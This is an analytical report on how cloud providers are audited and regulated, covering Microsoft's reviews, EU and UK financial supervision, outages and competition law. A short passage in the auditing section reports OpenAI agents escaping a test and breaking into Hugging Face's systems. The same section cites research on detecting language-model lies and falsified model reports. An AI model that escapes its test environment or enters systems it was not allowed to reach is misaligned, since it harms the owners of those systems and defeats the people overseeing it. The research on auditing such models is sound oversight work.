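The journalists put pressure on Microsoft through publicity, without any legal power over it. The company was also facing protests by its employees and pressure from investors. Shareholders will vote on 8 December 2026 on a proposal for a public report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks work. A similar proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Such votes are normally advisory, but directors rarely ignore a large minority for long.

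### How far two cases can be generalised

A service can hold all the usual certificates and still lack basic protections, as the stolen key showed. The Azure case showed that a company's own review can miss things that are in its records.

Two cases can't show how often these failures happen, and thousands of audits may have prevented breaches that nobody will ever hear about. The cases also don't show that Microsoft is worse than its competitors. It is a very large supplier to governments, so both spies and reporters have more reason to take an interest in it.

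These scandals are also a biased sample, because each came to light only when somebody had an unusual way of finding out. The State Department had paid for a log and written its own alert, and the journalists had sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. A provider with poorer logs and more loyal employees would have fewer public scandals, even if its conduct were worse.

### The Atlantic Council's argument

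The Atlantic Council's brief argues that cloud providers "operate without public accountability" for security. Its main evidence concerns the CVE system, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number. If customers run the flawed software themselves, its maker has to tell them to install a fix, but a cloud provider can repair a flaw in its service without telling anyone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board asked providers to list all security flaws in their cloud services. In 2024 Microsoft and Google agreed to list the critical ones, but each company decides which flaws are critical. A flaw without a CVE number, the standard public identifier, also can't appear in the government's public list of flaws that attackers have used. So a customer comparing two providers can't tell whether the one with fewer listed flaws is safer or just discloses fewer of them.

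The brief recommends a new review board with its own staff and the power to demand evidence. The first board managed without that power because Microsoft cooperated. A company expecting a report as damaging as the one on Microsoft might not cooperate, so the case for legal powers is stronger now than when the first board began.

Cloud providers answer to courts, shareholders and large customers, and regulators in some countries have powers over them, so "without public accountability" is too strong for the industry as a whole. But it fairly describes how Americans learn about cloud flaws, which is mostly when providers choose to disclose them.

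The problem may be worse among newer cloud companies, known as neoclouds. Brackett (2025) notes in *Cloudbusting*, an earlier Atlantic Council report, that neoclouds have no long record of security and that customers short of AI chips may overlook weak protection to get them. When security fails, customers often bear the consequences.

### The providers' case

Providers have good reasons for some of these arrangements.

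**Shared audits save money.** Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers and each sends two auditors for one week a year. That is 20,000 auditor-weeks a year, or about 385 auditors on site at any time, most of them asking the same questions. Letting so many strangers into secure buildings would also be dangerous. One good audit that every customer can read is better, but sharing an audit doesn't require the provider to choose the auditor or set the scope.

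**Disclosure can help attackers.** They could use a detailed description of a provider's defences, or news of a flaw that the provider has not yet fixed. The case against disclosing a flaw is much weaker once the provider has repaired it on its own servers. Some risk remains, because different clouds can share the same open-source software, and one provider's announcement could show attackers how to break into another. Providers could deal with this by warning each other privately and publishing later, but the Atlantic Council found no industry-wide system for doing so.

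The providers' strongest argument is that customers' data must stay closed. A provider that searched its customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation would endanger hospitals, law firms and dissidents, and governments could pressure it to search for things they disliked. The argument applies even to Unit 8200, which was allegedly violating other people's privacy on a far larger scale. But it only justifies keeping the provider's own staff out of the files, not withholding Covington's full findings, which came from Microsoft's business records.

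### How much access auditors need

Research on AI models offers a way to think about what an auditor loses when its access is limited. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, their access to a model's internals, and the number of queries they could make.

The value of seeing inside the model depended on the auditor's task. It helped little when the auditor was estimating how differently the model treated two groups of people. Asking more questions or using a larger network helped more. This makes sense, because the difference is an average of the model's answers.

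Another task was to catch a developer who reported a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The researchers scored the auditor by how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 no matter how many questions it asked. With full access, it scored about 0.7 on average.

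Auditors needed far less data to detect lies by language models when they had some access to the model's internals. An auditor with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by one with 3,000 conversations and no internal access. With both 3,000 conversations and internal access, the score rose to 0.98. But auditors with the most data and access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, so a good result in one audit may not carry over to the next.

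Two of the three tasks used tiny models built for the experiment, and none involved a cloud provider, so the numbers don't apply to cloud audits, though the distinction probably does. An auditor checking a data centre's yearly electricity use needs plenty of readings and little inside access. An auditor who suspects the company of supplying false records needs a source the company can't easily alter, because more of the same records won't help.

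Companies under investigation can also restrict access. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The Covington review had a similar weakness because Microsoft hired the investigators, excluded the customer's files from the review and published its own summary of the findings.

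For the most serious allegations, a military customer's contract could provide that, if there were strong evidence of misuse, an independent inspector bound to secrecy would examine a random sample of the customer's stored files and report only whether they broke the terms of service. Even a few hundred files would probably have shown whether the data in the Netherlands were phone calls. Few intelligence agencies would sign such a contract, and a provider that insisted on it would lose their business to one that didn't. A government would therefore have to impose the term on every provider in its territory.

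## Regulators with direct powers over cloud providers

Microsoft chose to cooperate with the Cyber Safety Review Board, and it hired the lawyers who reviewed its work for the Israeli military. Financial supervisors in the EU and the UK no longer have to depend on voluntary cooperation. They can select a cloud provider that many banks rely on, demand its records and inspect it. Competition regulators have separate powers over how providers treat their customers.

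### How the EU supervises banks' suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is an EU law meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial companies running when their technology fails. Each company must keep a register of its technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used those registers to look for critical suppliers. They considered how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, how much of their essential work depends on it and how hard it would be to replace.

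On 18 November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical providers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, alongside data centre operators and telecoms companies. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are not on the list, presumably because few banks depend on them yet.

One of the three authorities acts as each supplier's "lead overseer", as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The process then works like this:

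1. The lead overseer requests documents, questions staff and inspects premises.
2. It sends the supplier recommendations.
3. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't.
4. If the explanation is poor, the overseer can say so publicly. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell financial companies to suspend or end their contracts with the supplier.

A supplier that withholds documents or blocks an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day (€100 billion ÷ 365 × 1%), or about €500 million in total. There is no such penalty for rejecting a recommendation, so supervisors can't directly force a cloud provider to change its practices. Moving hundreds of banks off a large cloud quickly could also cause the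 disruption that the law is meant to prevent.

The suppliers pay for this supervision through compulsory fees. Unlike the buyers of a SOC 2 report, they don't choose who examines them.

Oversight is also more limited outside the EU. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. The overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object.

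So far, DORA has produced more public information about the financial sector than about any one provider. The first annual incident report attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. That third covers suppliers of every kind, so the large cloud providers account for less, and supervising them will do little about the other two-thirds. No recommendation to a named cloud provider appears to be public, nor does any penalty.

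Officials meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to also come under direct supervision as banks use more of their models, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

### The UK's slower start

The Bank of England began monitoring the financial sector's reliance on cloud providers in 2018. In 2021 its Financial Policy Committee concluded that this reliance could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed a law providing for this oversight in 2023, and the regime came into force in January 2025. It applies only to providers that the Treasury names as "critical third parties", and the Treasury named none for the next eighteen months.

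In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury named four companies in July: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began overseeing them jointly on 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

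The four companies must assess their own compliance every year, test how they would cope with severe failures, and report serious incidents in stages to regulators and affected customers. The regulators can also order a "skilled-person review", an investigation by an outside expert. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* points out that banks keep all their existing duties, so a bank can't avoid responsibility by blaming its cloud provider.

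| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| First designations | 19 suppliers, November 2025 | 4 suppliers, July 2026 |
| How supervisors seek changes | Recommendations, which a supplier may reject with reasons | Binding rules and directions |
| Last resort | Tell financial companies to stop using the supplier | Restrict or ban the supplier's services to financial companies |

The UK's powers are stronger than the EU's on this comparison, though its last-resort power is just as hard to use. In January 2026, UK and EU regulators signed an outline deal to cooperate on oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). They have good reason to cooperate because both now supervise the same American companies.

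### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A large failure at Amazon shortly before the first designations shows what these powers could add. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the disruption began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

The failure started in DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. Amazon uses automatic programs to keep that entry current. One program, running late, replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another program, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted the one now in use. This left the entry empty, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

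DynamoDB was working again in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers, which depends on it, had a backlog it could not clear. The equipment that spreads traffic among servers also had errors from 5:30 am until 2:09 pm.

During a large AWS outage, Signal stopped working, and Slack, Zoom and thousands of other sites and apps had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank and users of the tax authority's website also had trouble.

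Amazon posted updates throughout the outage and published a detailed account three days later. After a similar outage in 2023, it took four months to publish one. AWS promises a public summary whenever an outage has "broad and significant customer impact", and keeps each summary online for at least five years. This is a better record than Microsoft's after the theft of its signing key. But Amazon decides which outages qualify and what the summary includes, and customers cannot check it against the company's internal records.

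At the time of the outage, European financial supervisors could question the banks but had no direct authority over Amazon under the EU or UK regime. They gained that authority when the EU designated Amazon 29 days after the outage and the UK did so almost nine months after it. A 1962 law lets American banking regulators examine companies that provide services to banks, but the regulators keep their examination reports confidential.

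If the same thing happened now, UK regulators could require reports from Amazon during the outage and order an independent review afterwards. EU supervisors could demand the internal records behind the published account. These powers would help establish whether Amazon had told the full story and kept its promises. They would probably not have prevented the outage, because the defect was hidden in software that Amazon's engineers knew far better than any inspector could. Supervisors would do more good by asking why a British bank stops working when a database fails in Virginia, and by making the provider and the bank rehearse for such a failure.

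### Two outages in the autumn of 2026

On 20 October 2026 a power failure took part of Google Cloud's London region offline. It lasted seven hours and 52 minutes and affected 38 products, according to EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). The payments company Revolut had problems with its app and cards. Lloyds and HSBC separately reported trouble with customer access, which may or may not have had the same cause.

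*Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) calls the outage a real-world test of the UK's regime. It notes that another digital bank, Monzo, has built a completely separate backup bank for such an event, so the damage at Revolut resulted partly from Revolut's own design. The regulators can ask Google why the loss of one zone affected so many financial companies, but if they have asked, they have not published the answer.

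Microsoft had a much wider outage from 12 to 14 November. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that almost all NHS trusts lost email, some hospitals cancelled operations, and courts delayed trials. A minister told Parliament that there had been "no major critical service impacts" but conceded that a longer outage could have been more serious. The outage also affected financial firms, and *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes traders confirming deals by phone.

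The financial regulators oversee Microsoft only for its services to finance, so the new regime did not help the hospitals and courts. The government also lacks basic facts about its own dependence. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said ministers could not tell her committee how much they spend on IT or which companies they pay (UK Parliament's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026)). The government could get this information from its own invoices, without a disclosure law for cloud providers.

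Taylor Gese of the Future of Technology Institute, a think tank, told Breese that public services should spread their work over more providers. Fewer services would then usually fail at once, though total disruption would not necessarily fall. If ten hospitals share one email provider that fails for one day a year, all ten lose email on the same day. If they split evenly between two equally reliable providers, there will usually be two bad days a year, with five hospitals affected each time. The total is still ten hospital-days without email, but on either day the unaffected hospitals can take urgent work from the others.

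### Why few customers switch

Competition law is relevant because spreading work among providers is expensive. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the results of an inquiry into cloud services on 31 July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30–40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year.

The CMA had other evidence that customers were not staying simply because they were content, including returns at both companies that had remained well above their cost of capital. It blamed the low switching rate on "egress fees", which providers charge customers for moving data out, and on technical differences between clouds. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage when customers want to run Microsoft software, such as Windows Server, in the cloud.

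Egress fees are often a smaller obstacle to leaving a cloud provider than the work of rewriting software, though they attract the most attention. Suppose a company stores a million gigabytes and pays 5 cents a gigabyte, or $50,000, to move it elsewhere. If ten engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, then spend six months rewriting software that used the old provider's own features, their work costs $1 million. Abolishing the fee would cut the cost of leaving by less than 5%. It would matter much more to a company that uses two clouds together, because moving a million gigabytes between them every month would cost $600,000 a year at the same rate.

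Microsoft replied that the cloud market had never been so competitive, and pointed to record investment. The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", rather than imposing remedies itself. Designating them would require another investigation of up to nine months, but would then let the CMA write rules of conduct for each company.

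### The Digital Markets Act reaches the cloud

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large digital platforms. They are the first cloud services that the law covers.

A platform normally qualifies for regulation under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and its owner is large enough. Cloud services had escaped designation because providers mostly sell to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). The European Commission can also designate a service below those thresholds after an investigation. It opened investigations into Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure in November 2025 and told the companies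 its preliminary view in June.

The European Commission concludes in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* that Amazon and Microsoft have led the market for nearly two decades and that their proprietary technology makes switching difficult. It adds that their heavy investment in AI is reinforcing this position.

Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission ignored Google Cloud's growing power (Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Google's share of the worldwide market has indeed been rising, though estimates of its gap with Microsoft differ. Kirkwood cites 14% for Google and 21% for Microsoft, while Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026 show Google only three points behind. However, the Commission was judging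 positions in the EU that had lasted for years.

The companies have until June 2027 to comply. They will have to let customers take their data out continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software services on their clouds. Breaking the rules can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. But Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other duties were written with cloud computing in mind. The two main duties don't plainly cover the price of running Microsoft software on a rival's cloud, which was central to the CMA's findings. A third investigation, into whether the law can deal with unfair cloud practices at all, is still open.

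The Data Act, another EU law, may change prices sooner. It bans charges for switching cloud provider from 12 January 2027, and it also applies to Google and smaller providers.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission also wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to help achieve this, but the act is not yet law.

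The act, as the plan describes it, would mostly remove obstacles. Data centre projects that meet energy and water efficiency standards would get simpler permits. That could weaken oversight, because a permit hearing is often the only time residents can refuse a project or set terms. It could also strengthen disclosure if the simpler process were open only to operators that publish figures for each site, since others could then check whether a site was as efficient as its application promised.

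### Powers used so far

| Power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Naming critical suppliers to finance | Used by the EU and the UK |
| Penalties, binding directions or orders to stop using a cloud provider | No known use |
| Gatekeeper designation for cloud services | Used on 8 December; Amazon plans a court challenge |
| Gatekeeper duties and fines | Compliance due by June 2027 |
| UK conduct rules for cloud providers | Recommended as a possibility in July 2025; the decision imposed none |
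| Cloud and AI Development Act | Not in force |

The financial supervisors may have achieved more than the table suggests. Bank supervisors normally work in private, and a provider may fix a weakness as soon as an inspector asks about it. But outsiders can't tell successful private supervision from inactivity. Supervisors could help by publishing a yearly summary of the number of inspections, the types of weakness found and the share of recommendations that providers accepted, without exposing any provider's defences.

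### Cloud computing as a public utility

Some scholars want to regulate the cloud more like a railway or an electricity company. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI infrastructure costs so much to build, and switching suppliers is so difficult, that competition alone won't keep the market open. They would borrow several tools from utility regulation.

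**Equal treatment.** A provider would have to serve customers on fair terms and could not favour its own businesses. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Google, whose own AI developer competes with it. Suppose Google has 100,000 new chips, its own developer wants 80,000 and Anthropic wants 60,000. Google could fill its own order and leave Anthropic with 20,000. If it had to share the chips in proportion to demand, Anthropic would get about 43,000 (60/140 of the total). Google's developer could then claim to need 240,000, which would cut Anthropic's share back to 20,000. To stop this, a regulator would have to examine Google's internal plans and past use, which would require much better information than anyone outside Google has now.

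**A duty to serve** would protect customers from losing access to computing over a commercial dispute. It could also make it harder for a provider to drop a customer for misconduct, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit, so the law would need to list acceptable grounds for refusal.

Cloud providers might have to separate from businesses that compete with their customers. Separating Google's cloud business from its AI developer would remove the cloud business's incentive to favour that developer. The cloud business would also become an outside supplier that could check the developer's reports of how much computing it uses. The drawbacks could be serious, because Google designs its chips and models together.

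Governments could build computing centres and rent them out. Ministers would have to answer for the centres in parliament, and public information laws would usually cover their records. The main difficulty is scale. The UK has put £500 million into its sovereign AI fund, according to Breese, while the five largest cloud operators spend that much in less than half a day. A public cloud of that size could serve researchers and some essential services but would not keep hyperscalers' prices down.

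Opponents reply that utility regulation would slow investment because a company will build less if it expects a regulator to take away the profits, and that separation could end projects that only an integrated company can finance. However, regulators who set prices by allowing a fixed return on capital can encourage companies to invest too much, a problem the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962. If capital costs a company 8% a year and the regulator allows 10%, every extra $1 billion of buildings adds $20 million a year to profit. Residents who already worry about data centres would not welcome this incentive to build more.

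They also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. The US Interstate Commerce Commission, set up in 1887 to restrain the railways, later spent decades protecting railways and existing trucking firms from competition. A cloud regulator would face a few very rich companies that know far more than it does. This risk exists under lighter rules too. The EU's blanket confidentiality clause for data centres matched text that Microsoft and a trade association had proposed.

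The most persuasive counterargument is that competition already keeps prices down. Google has been gaining on Amazon, neoclouds have entered the market, and in June 2025 Amazon cut its prices for some Nvidia chips by up to 45%. But competition for new AI customers does little for a hospital whose records have been on one cloud for ten years, so the case for rules on switching is fairly strong. The case for price controls is weak while new companies can still get chips and undercut the incumbents, but it would be stronger if they no longer could.
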